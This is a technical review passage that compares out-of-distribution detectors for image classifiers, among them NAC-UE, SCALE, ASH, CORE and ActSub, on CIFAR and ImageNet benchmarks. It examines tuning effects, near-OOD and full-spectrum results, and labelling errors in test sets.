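| Mahalanobis | 89.72% | 69.39% | 74.25% | 92.60% | 3 | Liu and colleagues |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 92.20% | 82.92% | 86.39% | 92.60% | 3 | Liu and colleagues |
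| Energy, rerun | 91.61% | 79.34% | 88.83% | 78.36% | 1 | Kim and colleagues |
| ReAct, rerun | 91.21% | 79.50% | 93.27% | 84.97% | 1 | Kim and colleagues |
| SCALE | 88.57% | 81.03% | 96.23% | 74.48% | 1 | Kim and colleagues |

The table leaves out FPR95 because the two papers' figures don't seem to measure the same thing. For energy on CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 is 56.59% in one and 79.73% in the other, although the AUROCs differ by less than half a point.

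On CIFAR-10, NAC-UE scores 1.1 points higher than ViM, the next best method, 1.6 higher than nearest neighbours and 3.4 higher than energy. NAC-UE and ViM are almost equal on MNIST, and most of the gap between them comes from SVHN and Places365. The standard deviation over the three runs is 0.50 points for NAC-UE and 0.24 for ViM, so NAC-UE's lead over ViM is probably real but small.

The lead on CIFAR-100 is larger. NAC-UE is 4.1 points ahead of relative Mahalanobis distance (the best of the other detectors), 4.6 ahead of nearest neighbours and 7.2 ahead of energy. It is 5.28 points ahead of ViM. Liu and colleagues give that lead as 4.58 points, which is actually the lead over nearest neighbours.

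Newer shaping methods still score below NAC-UE on both CIFAR sets. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the best shaping method on CIFAR-10 is their own absolute scaling with anti-coherence, at 93.13%, and the best on CIFAR-100 is the version of AdaSCALE that scales the logits, at 82.75%. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, however, SCALE reaches 96.23% and Kim and colleagues' method reaches 96.38%, both about one percentage point above NAC-UE.

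Kim and colleagues didn't rerun NAC-UE, so these comparisons combine results from two test setups. Energy and ReAct appear in both papers, so we can use their scores to compare the setups. On ImageNet, both detectors score 0.4 to 0.7 points lower in Kim and colleagues' rerun, so an easier test can't explain why SCALE is ahead of NAC-UE on the ResNet-50.

The CIFAR-10 results are less comparable between the papers. On MNIST, energy has a mean AUROC of 94.32% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.53 points, but it reaches 99.43% in the rerun. That is two standard deviations above the mean, and no value among three can lie that far from their own mean, so the rerun must have used a different network or processed the images differently. We can therefore learn little from a difference of a point or two between the papers on CIFAR-10.

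### The failure on Places365

With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, NAC-UE does well on three of the four far-OOD sets but poorly on the scene photographs of Places365. Fifteen of the 21 other detectors, including the maximum softmax probability, do better on Places365. The table compares NAC-UE with some of the other detectors, using Liu and colleagues' results. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector combines distances from several layers, as Lee and colleagues originally proposed.

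| Detector | MNIST | SVHN | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAC-UE | 93.15% | 92.40% | 89.32% | 73.05% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 79.74% | 84.89% | 83.65% | 83.40% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.08% | 78.42% | 77.32% | 79.22% |
| ViM | 81.89% | 83.14% | 85.91% | 75.85% |
| Gram matrices | 80.71% | 95.55% | 70.79% | 46.38% |
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | 98.21% | 53.76% | 69.75% | 42.27% |

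NAC-UE's average on CIFAR-100 depends heavily on the choice of test sets. NAC-UE scores higher than relative Mahalanobis distance by 13.4 points on MNIST, 7.5 on SVHN and 5.7 on Textures, but lower by 10.4 on Places365. Leaving out MNIST would reduce its average lead from 4.1 points to 0.9.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable neurons, which they expect in less accurate classifiers. With the more accurate CIFAR-10 network, NAC-UE reaches 91.85% on Places365.

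The paper's other results don't fit this explanation well. The same CIFAR-100 network and histograms give good results on digits, house numbers and textures, so for the explanation to hold, unstable neurons would have to affect scene photographs far more than these other images. NAC-UE's lowest far-OOD result on the ImageNet ResNet-50 is 91.45%, even though that network is slightly less accurate than the CIFAR-100 one.

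Places365 also resembles CIFAR-100 in content, which may explain part of the result. CIFAR-100 has classes such as sea, forest, road and skyscraper, while CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the softmax baseline should then do poorly on Places365 too, and Places365 is its best result of the four.

A more likely cause is that NAC-UE relies mostly on the classifier's earlier stages, since the last stage alone was barely better than chance on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues note that shallow layers respond more to an image's style and deep layers more to its meaning. Digits and close-up textures differ from CIFAR-100 photographs in style, but scene photographs differ much less. A detector that depends mainly on style would therefore do poorly on Places365 and well on the other three sets.

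Results from two other detectors that use earlier layers support this view. Gram matrices and multi-layer Mahalanobis distance each reach at least 95% on one of the other sets, but both fall below chance on Places365. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which keeps only the feature directions that help separate the classes, is the best of all 22 detectors on that set. This evidence is indirect because Liu and colleagues compare the stages only on the average of the four sets. Testing each stage on Places365 alone would settle the question.

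### How averaging decides the ImageNet ranking

ASH scores higher than NAC-UE on the ResNet-50 (95.74% against 95.29%), but it falls to 51.55%, close to chance, on the ViT-B/16 because that network's features include negative values. Liu and colleagues rank the detectors by their averages over the two networks, which are 94.22% for NAC-UE, 92.76% for ViM and 73.65% for ASH.

They report that NAC-UE leads on every ImageNet test set. This is true of the averages over the two networks, but NAC-UE is first in only one of the six individual results, Textures on the ViT-B/16. With the ResNet-50, ASH leads on iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, and ViM narrowly leads on Textures. With the ViT-B/16, relative Mahalanobis distance leads on iNaturalist and plain Mahalanobis distance leads on OpenImage-O. NAC-UE has the best averages because it is never far behind the leader, while most of its rivals do badly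 on one network or the other.

The ranking on the ViT-B/16 alone also depends on the choice of test sets. NAC-UE is 0.6 points ahead of Mahalanobis distance over all three sets, but without Textures, Mahalanobis distance would lead 94.20% to 92.65%.

An average over networks is useful for choosing one detector for many classifiers, but someone with a single classifier can choose the detector that works best on it, which for a ResNet-50 would be ASH or SCALE. The average also combines very different failures. ASH's average is much worse than the maximum softmax probability's 85.64%, although ASH is more than ten points better on the ResNet-50.

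The version of ASH also affects the results. Liu and colleagues' tables don't specify the version, but the figures appear to be for ASH-B. The CIFAR-100 figure and the near-OOD results for the same detector together give an average of 79.79%, exactly what Guglielmo and Masana report for ASH-B. ASH-S does better on some of these benchmarks. Kim and colleagues report that it scores 96.21% on the ResNet-50 and 87.66% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.74% and 78.49% in the earlier tables.

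Mahalanobis distance shows the opposite pattern to ASH, with an average AUROC of 74.25% on the ResNet-50 and 92.60% on the ViT-B/16. Its ResNet-50 results range from 63.67% on iNaturalist to 89.80% on Textures. Kim and colleagues found the same contrast in their rerun, with averages over near and far sets of 66.58% on the ResNet-50 and 86.77% on the ViT-B/16. Nearest-neighbour distance differed much less between the two models in that rerun, with 81.69% on the ResNet-50 and 84.01% on the ViT-B/16, perhaps because it normalises the features and doesn't fit a covariance.

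NAC-UE's results on the two networks differ by only about two points, but for the ViT-B/16, Liu and colleagues used 50 times as many training images to build the histograms and chose new settings for every layer. The results therefore show that NAC-UE can be adapted to both networks, but not that one configuration works on both.

NAC-UE also worked on ImageNet classifiers trained specifically for OOD detection. Liu and colleagues tried three training methods and replaced each method's own score with NAC-UE. The AUROC rose from 83.94% to 93.90% for a network with an extra output that estimates confidence, from 90.00% to 93.28% for one that also learned to predict how an image had been rotated, and from 85.51% to 94.61% for GODIN, which changes the final layer. All three results are below the 95.29% that NAC-UE reaches on the standard ResNet-50, so these training methods don't seem to have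 helped NAC-UE.

### The role of validation outliers

Some of these detectors were tuned more on example OOD images than others. The maximum softmax probability, energy with a fixed temperature and relative Mahalanobis distance have no settings to tune. ReAct, ASH and SCALE each have one, a percentile, and NAC-UE has three per layer.

Liu and colleagues tuned NAC-UE on OpenOOD's validation outliers by searching three bin counts, six values for the number of images that fill a bin, and five or six steepness values, for a total of 90 or 108 combinations per layer. Kim and colleagues tried only three percentiles for ReAct and seven for SCALE. A larger search is more likely to find settings that happen to suit the outliers. If those outliers resemble the test images, the detector's test score will also be higher than a user without such examples could expect.

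OpenImage-O supplies both validation and test images, so tuning on the validation images could give NAC-UE an unusually good result on this dataset. Instead, OpenImage-O is NAC-UE's weakest ImageNet test set on both networks. But it is also hard for most other detectors, so this result doesn't rule out a more general benefit from tuning on photographs.

### Tuning without example outliers

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned the same detectors on outliers from different OpenOOD datasets and found that the results varied enough to change the detectors' ranking. They then developed a way to choose the detectors' settings using only the classifier's training data.

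The method treats some of the known classes as unfamiliar. It picks M classes at random, trains a new network on the remaining classes and uses images from the M excluded classes as outliers. It repeats this with N random choices of classes and draws S tuning sets for each network. An automated search then looks for the detector settings φ that maximise the average

(1/N) Σ_i (1/S) Σ_j AUROC(φ; network i, tuning set j).

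Averaging over many networks and samples keeps the settings from depending on a single choice of classes. After the search, the detector applies the chosen settings to the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues excluded one to five classes and trained ten networks for each number, 50 in total. They trained another 30 for ImageNet. The detector is still post-hoc because the deployed classifier doesn't change, but tuning the detector takes far more computing time than running it. They tested only convolutional networks and note that the method would take a lot of computation for larger models.

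They compared this approach with two substitutes for real outliers that are easier to obtain. One is images of random Gaussian noise, which Sun, Guo and Li used for ReAct. The other is ID images with small adversarial changes that increase the classifier's loss. The table shows the average AUROC on ImageNet's far-OOD sets with a ResNet-50. VRA is a shaping method that sets small activations to zero and clips large ones. The piecewise-linear function is the seven-parameter shaping function described earlier.

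| Detector | Settings to tune | OpenOOD outliers | Excluded classes | Gaussian noise | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 93.67% | 92.64% | 93.58% | 90.66% |
| ASH | 1 | 95.74% | 95.26% | 94.12% | 95.60% |
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 90.18% | 89.93% | 78.87% | 90.15% |
| VRA | 3 | 94.89% | 91.85% | 92.02% | 87.99% |
| Piecewise-linear function | 7 | 95.27% | 91.90% | 93.38% | 90.26% |

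Real outliers give the best result for every detector. Replacing them with excluded classes worsens results by 0.3 to 1.0 points for detectors with one setting, 3.0 for VRA and 3.4 for the piecewise-linear function. It also moves ReAct from fourth place to second. Mondal and colleagues describe their results as generally comparable to those with real outliers, which is fair for the simple detectors but less so for the flexible ones on this benchmark.

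The losses are smaller on the far-OOD sets for CIFAR. With excluded classes instead of the standard outliers, the piecewise-linear function's score drops from 92.66% to 90.63% on CIFAR-10 and by 0.3 points on CIFAR-100. ASH improves from 78.49% to 80.71% on CIFAR-10, so the standard outliers do not always give the best results.

Mondal and colleagues' main claim is that their method beats the two substitutes for detectors with several settings. On CIFAR-10, it does so for the piecewise-linear function, averaging 90.63% on the far sets against 88.40% for adversarial images and 87.19% for noise. On ImageNet's far sets, however, Gaussian noise does better for both VRA and the piecewise-linear function. Mondal and colleagues also write that their method gives the best result for the piecewise-linear function on all five ImageNet test sets with the ResNet-50, but their results table shows it ahead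 on only three.

The ImageNet results are probably weaker partly because the excluded classes come from the same dataset as the ID images. These classes resemble near-OOD inputs, and settings that separate them well may not be the best for clearly different images. Mondal and colleagues expected these harder examples to prepare a detector for both kinds of input.

The choice of M may also be a weak point. The method keeps the value of M that gives the highest AUROC on newly drawn images from the excluded classes. This may favour an easier version of the simulated task. On ImageNet-200, the method chose ten excluded classes for both ASH and the piecewise-linear function, but thirty would have raised the average AUROC on the real test sets by about 0.9 points for each.

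Mondal and colleagues didn't test NAC-UE, so we don't know how much worse it would perform if it were tuned without real outliers. The drop could be large, because NAC-UE has more settings than the piecewise-linear function and a badly chosen sigmoid can reduce it almost to chance. Its lead over ViM in the two-network ImageNet average is 1.5 points, less than half of what the piecewise-linear function lost on the ResNet-50. Its larger leads over energy also combine the benefits of coverage and tuning, since energy used no outliers. Separating the two would require tuning NAC-UE on excluded classes, or fixing its settings in advance, and comparing it again with the untuned scores.

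## Results on images close to the training classes

A new class can share body parts, textures and backgrounds with a training class. If the network has learned only these shared features, an image of the new class can put every neuron in a familiar state and produce a high logit. Detectors based on coverage, distance or logits would then all accept the image. How often this happens depends on what the network has learned beyond the features that separate the training classes.

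### Two unseen dog breeds

Suppose a classifier tells beagles from huskies with four penultimate-layer features: drooping ears, a brown-and-white coat, upright ears and thick grey fur. Beagles produce the feature values (3, 3, 0, 0) and huskies (0, 0, 3, 3). The first two features have a weight of 1 for beagle and −1 for husky, and the last two have the opposite weights. A beagle therefore gets logits of 6 and −6 and an energy score of 6.0.

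Like a beagle, a basset hound has drooping ears and a brown-and-white coat. Its legs are shorter and its body is longer, but the network doesn't need those differences to separate beagles from huskies and may have no feature for them. If it has none, the basset has the same features as the beagle, (3, 3, 0, 0), and no score computed from these features can detect it. Earlier layers might still respond to the long body, which is one reason to record their neurons as well.

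An Old English sheepdog has drooping ears and thick grey fur, so its features are (3, 0, 0, 3). Each value is common in training, but both logits are 0, so the energy score is only log 2, or about 0.7, and energy detects the sheepdog easily. NAC-UE on these features misses it completely, because the uniform prediction makes each neuron's output times its influence zero, a value each neuron also had on half of the training images.

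Familiar states therefore don't guarantee high logits. Both kinds of detector miss the basset because it produces both familiar states and high logits, so it matters how often real near-OOD images produce each.

### Neuron states on near-OOD images

Liu and colleagues tested NAC-UE on near-OOD images, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. The table gives the average AUROC over CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and how far it is below the same detector's far-OOD average.

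| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Points below far-OOD average |
|---|---|---|
| NAC-UE | 90.88% | 3.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64% | 2.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80% | 2.4 |
| Energy | 87.58% | 3.6 |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 3.3 |
| ASH | 75.27% | 3.2 |

If near-OOD images left every neuron in a familiar state, NAC-UE would score close to 50%. It scores higher, so most of these images must still put some neurons in unusual states. But this is a mild test of the argument, because CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles, and many CIFAR-100 classes, such as bottles, have few parts in common with them. An unseen breed of dog would be much closer to a known class.

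NAC-UE's score drops more than any other detector's in the table. Its lead over nearest neighbours shrinks from 1.6 points on the far-OOD sets to 0.24 on the near-OOD sets, which is too small to call a real lead. On the far-OOD sets, the two detectors' averages had standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.14 points across the three trained networks. If the near-OOD averages vary as much and independently, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, larger than the 0.24-point lead. NAC-UE's lead over energy is 3.3 points, almost the same as on the far-OOD sets, and is unlikely to be due to chance.

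Tuning may also have helped NAC-UE here, because the validation outliers and one of the two near-OOD test sets come from Tiny ImageNet. The nearest-neighbours method could be tuned on the same outliers, but it has only one setting to adjust, while a four-stage NAC-UE has twelve.

A near-OOD test with CIFAR-100 as the ID set would probably be harder for NAC-UE. With this ID set, the method seems to rely on early stages of the network that are sensitive to style. CIFAR-10 images have nearly the same style as CIFAR-100 images, so those stages would have little difference to detect.

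### Logits on near-OOD images

The second condition is that near-OOD images produce high logits. This is easy to check because Guglielmo and Masana report the mean and standard deviation of the energy score for each test set.

| ID set and network | Images | Mean energy score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet (ID) | 17.16 | 4.38 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SSB-hard | 14.02 | 3.25 |
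| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | NINCO | 13.14 | 2.55 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | 11.39 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 (ID) | 11.14 | 3.75 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 7.74 | 2.07 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 7.35 | 1.79 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | MNIST | 7.68 | 1.67 |

On ImageNet, near-OOD images have higher energy scores than iNaturalist images, but on average they still score below ID images. The condition therefore holds for only some of them. If the scores follow Gaussian distributions, about one in six SSB-hard images scores higher than the average ID image, compared with about one in 17 NINCO images and fewer than one in a thousand iNaturalist images.

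The same assumption links the table to AUROC:

AUROC ≈ Φ((μ_ID − μ_OOD) / √(σ_ID² + σ_OOD²)),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. For SSB-hard, this gives Φ(3.14/5.45), or 71.8%, very close to the measured 72.08%. For iNaturalist, it gives 88.9%, compared with a measured 90.63%. The approximation is good enough to show why SSB-hard is difficult: its mean is only 3.1 points below that of the ID images, while the mean for iNaturalist is 5.8 points below.

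On a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST digits have almost the same mean energy score, although the digits share no parts or backgrounds with the training classes. Shared features therefore can't explain the digits' high logits, though they may explain those of the photographs.

### Activation shaping on SSB-hard and NINCO

Activation shaping can help only when a near-OOD image has different features from the known class it resembles. The next table gives the AUROCs that Zöngür and colleagues list for the ImageNet ResNet-50.

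| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.09% | 79.95% | 88.41% |
| Energy | 72.08% | 79.70% | 90.63% |
| ReAct | 73.03% | 81.73% | 96.34% |
| ASH-S | 74.72% | 84.54% | 97.72% |
| SCALE | 77.35% | 85.37% | 98.02% |
| ViM | 65.54% | 78.63% | 89.56% |

SCALE improves on energy by 5.3 points on SSB-hard and 5.7 on NINCO, so shaping is useful for near-OOD images on this network. But hard sets are still harder for SCALE than easy ones. It makes about one mistake in 50 when comparing an ID image with an iNaturalist image, and more than one in five when comparing an ID image with an SSB-hard image. ReAct gains 5.7 points on iNaturalist but only one point on SSB-hard, which suggests that images from related classes seldom cause the abnormally high activations that clipping removes.

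Shaping activations hardly improves detection on CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 against CIFAR-10 and found an AUROC of 79.2% for energy, 79.4% for SCALE and 75.4% for ReAct. Against Tiny ImageNet, energy reached 80.3%, SCALE 80.2% and ReAct 79.2%.

Ranked Activation Shift can also make detection worse on images close to the training classes. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, Guglielmo and Masana found that it raised the energy score's AUROC by 4.79 points on iNaturalist and 3.45 on NINCO but lowered it by 0.80 on SSB-hard. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, it raised AUROC by 1.26 points on Tiny ImageNet and lowered it by 1.52 on CIFAR-10. The method keeps only the order of an image's activations, and images from closely related classes may activate the same neurons in much the same order.

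Regmi reports larger gains for AdaSCALE, which changes SCALE's percentile for each image. On a ResNet-50, its reported AUROC is 6.44% higher than SCALE's on near-OOD sets and 0.79% higher on far-OOD sets. Across eight ImageNet networks, its near-OOD AUROC is 8.96% higher than that of OptFS, which replaces activations with a step function. Its average AUROC over the eight networks is still about 12 points lower on near-OOD sets than on far-OOD sets.

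Guglielmo and Masana's comparison suggests a smaller gain for AdaSCALE over SCALE. In their ResNet-50 results, AdaSCALE averages 91.62% over the two near and three far sets and SCALE averages 90.42%, a difference of 1.2 points. Regmi's figures would imply a difference of more than two points, whether those figures are percentage points or relative improvements. The two papers may have tuned SCALE differently.

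### CORE: scoring the rest of the features separately

If the basset produces the same logits as a beagle, only features that don't affect those logits can reveal the difference. Yang and colleagues' detector, CORE, looks for such evidence by splitting the features a into two parts. If w_c is the row of W for the predicted class c, the part along w_c is

a_∥ = (a · w_c / ‖w_c‖²) w_c,

and the residual is a_⊥ = a − a_∥. The first part alone determines the predicted class's logit, apart from the constant b_c.

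CORE then checks whether the residual points in the usual direction for the predicted class. From a few training images per class, it computes the average residual and scales it to length 1, which gives a direction m_c. A new image gets the membership score

S_mem = cos(a_⊥, m_c).

CORE combines this with the energy score by subtracting each score's training mean, dividing by its training standard deviation and adding the results.

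Suppose the beagle-husky network had a fifth feature for short legs, with zero weight for both classes. Its value is 0 for beagles and 2 for bassets. With w_c = (1, 1, −1, −1, 0), a beagle's residual is (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0) and a basset's is (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2). The cosine between them is 0.83. If real beagles have an average cosine of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the basset is 2.4 standard deviations below average. Its energy score is still 6.0, the same as a beagle's, so only the residual distinguishes the two. Without the fifth feature, CORE would fail like the other detectors.

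The method needs little data. Yang and colleagues used about 13 training images per class for ImageNet, and using the full training set raised the average AUROC by at most 0.8 points. The table shows their near-OOD results.

| ID set and network | Near-OOD set | Energy | SCALE | MDS++ | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 80.3% | 80.2% | 74.8% | 79.3% |
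| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 77.8% | 75.8% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Tiny ImageNet | 77.8% | 76.4% | 77.1% | 78.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SSB-hard | 70.3% | 72.0% | 59.0% | 67.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | NINCO | 79.5% | 83.6% | 77.0% | 82.5% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | SSB-hard | 71.5% | 68.6% | 71.0% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | NINCO | 77.8% | 69.9% | 84.5% | 83.5% |
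| ImageNet, Swin-B | SSB-hard | 79.1% | 79.0% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | NINCO | 84.4% | 85.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

CORE beats plain energy in only five of the ten rows. It does so on NINCO with all three ImageNet networks, but on SSB-hard only with Swin-B. Yang and colleagues report a 3.2-point lead over the next best detector in that case, but their full results include another feature-based score, CoP, at 82.4%, which reduces the lead to 0.7 points.

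Their choice of near-OOD sets also favours CORE. They count ImageNet-O, another set of images from outside the ImageNet classes, as near-OOD. With a ResNet-50, CORE reaches 92.9% on it, compared with 75.0% for energy and 82.4% for SCALE. CORE averages 81.0% over the near-OOD sets and SCALE averages 79.3%, but when ImageNet-O is excluded, CORE falls to 75.1% and SCALE leads with 77.8%.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the membership score becomes less reliable when a new class is very close to the known ones, because its residuals point in the same directions as theirs. They give CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 as an example and consider the problem inherent to any score of class membership. This limits CORE most in cases like the basset.

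Their explanation for why the two scores complement each other is also weaker than it seems. They argue that the scores tend to fail on different images because a_∥ and a_⊥ are orthogonal, but the energy score uses all the logits, and the residual affects every logit except the predicted one. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the residual keeps all but one of 2,048 directions, so it contains most of the information the classifier uses to compare classes. The measured correlation between the two scores on ID images is better evidence. It was at most 0.32 on four of the five networks and 0.49 on the WideResNet.

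### Activation Subspaces: shaping only what affects the logits

Zöngür and colleagues divide the features differently, into the decisive part that ActSub shapes and the insignificant part that it compares with training images. They expect the decisive part to be better for near-OOD images and the insignificant part for far-OOD images. The following averages for the ImageNet ResNet-50 support this.

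| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE on all features | 81.36% | 96.53% |
| SCALE without the null space of W | 81.68% | 96.35% |
| SCALE on the decisive part | 84.90% | 93.58% |
| Similarity of the insignificant part | 67.51% | 92.74% |
| ActSub (decisive and insignificant parts) | 84.24% | 96.96% |

ActSub's near-OOD gain comes entirely from the decisive part. Adding the insignificant part lowers the near-OOD average by 0.7 points but raises the far-OOD average by 3.4. ActSub with SCALE reaches 81.14% on SSB-hard and 87.35% on NINCO, 3.8 and 2.0 points higher than SCALE alone.

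Zöngür and colleagues attribute the gain to less interference from the insignificant part. This is possible, but directions with no effect on the logits seem to cause little of the interference. Removing them improves near-OOD detection by only 0.3 points (second row of the table). Most of the gain appears when ActSub also removes directions that affect the logits weakly.

One of these weak directions is p = W⁺**1**, where **1** is a vector of ones. Moving the features along p raises all the logits by the same amount, so it changes the energy score but not the softmax probabilities. Zöngür and colleagues found that on the ResNet-50, p is almost the same as the weakest direction that still affects the logits. ActSub therefore removes p from the decisive part, along with much of the level common to all the logits. That might help on near-OOD images, where the relative support for different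 classes may be more informative, and hurt on some far-OOD images. In a separate test, shaping only the decisive part lowered SCALE's AUROC on Textures from 97.37% to 89.09% but raised it slightly on iNaturalist.

ActSub's effect depends on the shaping method and the network. With ASH-S, ActSub gains 6.0 points on SSB-hard and 2.9 on NINCO. With ReAct, it gains 2.1 points on NINCO but loses 1.5 on SSB-hard. On a ViT-B/16, it raises SCALE's near-OOD average from 59.03% to 77.12%, which is still below the 80.09% that relative Mahalanobis distance reaches without shaping.

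Tuning may explain part of the gain. Zöngür and colleagues added ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, to the ID images they used to choose the settings for the decisive part. This favours settings that are insensitive to style. A fair test of the split itself would tune plain SCALE on the same images.

The results of ActSub and CORE both fit the view that evidence about closely related classes lies mainly in directions that the classifier uses, and less in those that it ignores. ActSub's insignificant part detects near-OOD images poorly. When Zöngür and colleagues compared images by the decisive part instead, near-OOD AUROC was higher, at 70.18%. CORE does find useful evidence in what it calls the part that the classifier discards, but it removes only the direction of the predicted class and keeps those of all the other classes. The residual therefore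 still shows which other classes an image resembles, such as which other breeds a beagle looks most like.

### Altered images of known classes

A sketch or a blurred photograph of a beagle still shows a beagle. Full-spectrum tests count such images as in-distribution, so a detector loses points for rejecting them. Guglielmo and Masana ran these tests on ImageNet and ImageNet-200. The last two columns give averages over all five out-of-distribution sets.

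| Detector | SSB-hard, ImageNet | NINCO, ImageNet | iNaturalist, ImageNet | ImageNet average | ImageNet-200 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 56.66% | 64.93% | 76.35% | 67.71% | 61.41% |
| Energy | 52.93% | 60.28% | 74.01% | 66.67% | 58.96% |
| ReAct | 55.34% | 64.51% | 87.93% | 73.64% | 60.86% |
| ASH | 54.66% | 66.38% | 89.23% | 76.25% | 67.18% |
| Ranked Activation Shift | 51.45% | 63.17% | 82.69% | 70.25% | 63.61% |
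| GradNorm | 61.33% | 64.06% | 87.62% | 75.17% | 63.17% |
| ViM | 45.88% | 59.12% | 72.22% | 69.06% | 64.40% |

The ImageNet results are for a ResNet-50, and the ImageNet-200 results are for a ResNet-18. On ImageNet, Energy's AUROC on SSB-hard drops from 72.08% in the standard test to 52.93%, close to chance. On ImageNet-200, it is 47.56%, and ASH's is 50.96%.

We can work out what this means for the altered images alone. If they make up a share w of the ID images, the full-spectrum AUROC is a weighted average:

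A_full = (1 − w) A_original + w A_altered.

Since A_full (52.93%) is lower than A_original (72.08%), A_altered, the AUROC with which energy separates altered ImageNet images from SSB-hard, must be below 52.93% for any value of w. If half of the ID images were altered, A_altered would be 2 × 52.93 − 72.08, or about 34%. Energy would then rate an altered image of a known class as less familiar than an image of a new class in about two of three comparisons.

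Energy also drops more than the softmax baseline between the standard ImageNet test and the full-spectrum test. Its average is 2.5 points higher than that of maximum softmax probability in the first but 1.0 point lower in the second. This may be because the level of the activations changes. If blur halves all the features of the beagle in the first example, its logits become 3 and −3 and its energy score falls from 6.0 to 3.0, but its softmax probability is still 99.8%.

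ASH has the best average on both ID sets, so shaping can still help when the ID images vary in style. But its advantage comes from the far-OOD sets, and on SSB-hard with the ResNet-50, it does worse than the softmax baseline. Regmi reports that AdaSCALE also consistently outperforms its rivals in full-spectrum tests.

Detectors that record neuron states face a more basic difficulty. They learn which states are common from unaltered training images, and a familiar object in an unusual style can produce unusual states. This happened when Liu and colleagues compared photographs with sketches to show that OOD images cause abnormal neuron behaviour. The images came from PACS, a dataset that contains the same classes in several styles. The neurons were in the last stage of a ResNet-50, so even late neurons responded to the change in style. Under the definition used in full-spectrum tests, these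 sketches are ID images, so a detector that flags them is making a mistake.

Adding altered images to the training record would make their states count as familiar, but OOD images that share those states would then count as familiar too. A detector that depends on early layers should be especially vulnerable to this, though results for other multi-layer detectors only partly support that prediction. In the full-spectrum test on ImageNet-200, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector has an AUROC of only 34.22% on SSB-hard, while Gram matrices, which also use several layers, have the highest of all the detectors, at 59.12%.

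Full-spectrum tests count the rejection of a blurred beagle against the detector even if the network would have misclassified the image.

### Errors in the test sets

Near-OOD test sets are also more prone to labelling errors, because their images come from classes that resemble the training classes or often appear with them. In a test of the beagle-husky classifier, a photograph labelled "leash" might count as OOD even though it shows a beagle on a leash. A good detector would accept this image, and the test would count that as an error.

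The effect on AUROC is easy to estimate. Suppose a share e of the OOD test images actually shows known classes, and these images score like ordinary ID images. A detector whose true AUROC is A then gets

A_measured = (1 − e) A + 0.5e.

With e = 20%, the measured AUROC would be 90% for a perfect detector and 74% for one with a true AUROC of 80%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16, so labelling errors also make detectors look more alike than they are.

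Zhang and colleagues removed such overlaps from some of the OpenOOD test sets. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein published NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") in 2023. They selected its images by hand to exclude objects from the ImageNet classes, so the set is much smaller than SSB-hard.

Labelling errors might therefore explain some of the drop in scores on SSB-hard, but probably not all of it. If NINCO had no errors and the correctly labelled images in SSB-hard were exactly as difficult as those in NINCO, 26% of SSB-hard images would have to show known classes to account for energy's drop from 79.70% to 72.08% on the ResNet-50. The same calculation gives 23% for SCALE, 17% for ActSub with SCALE and 46% for ViM. SSB-hard has only one error rate, so at least some of these differences must reflect how well each detector handles its new classes.
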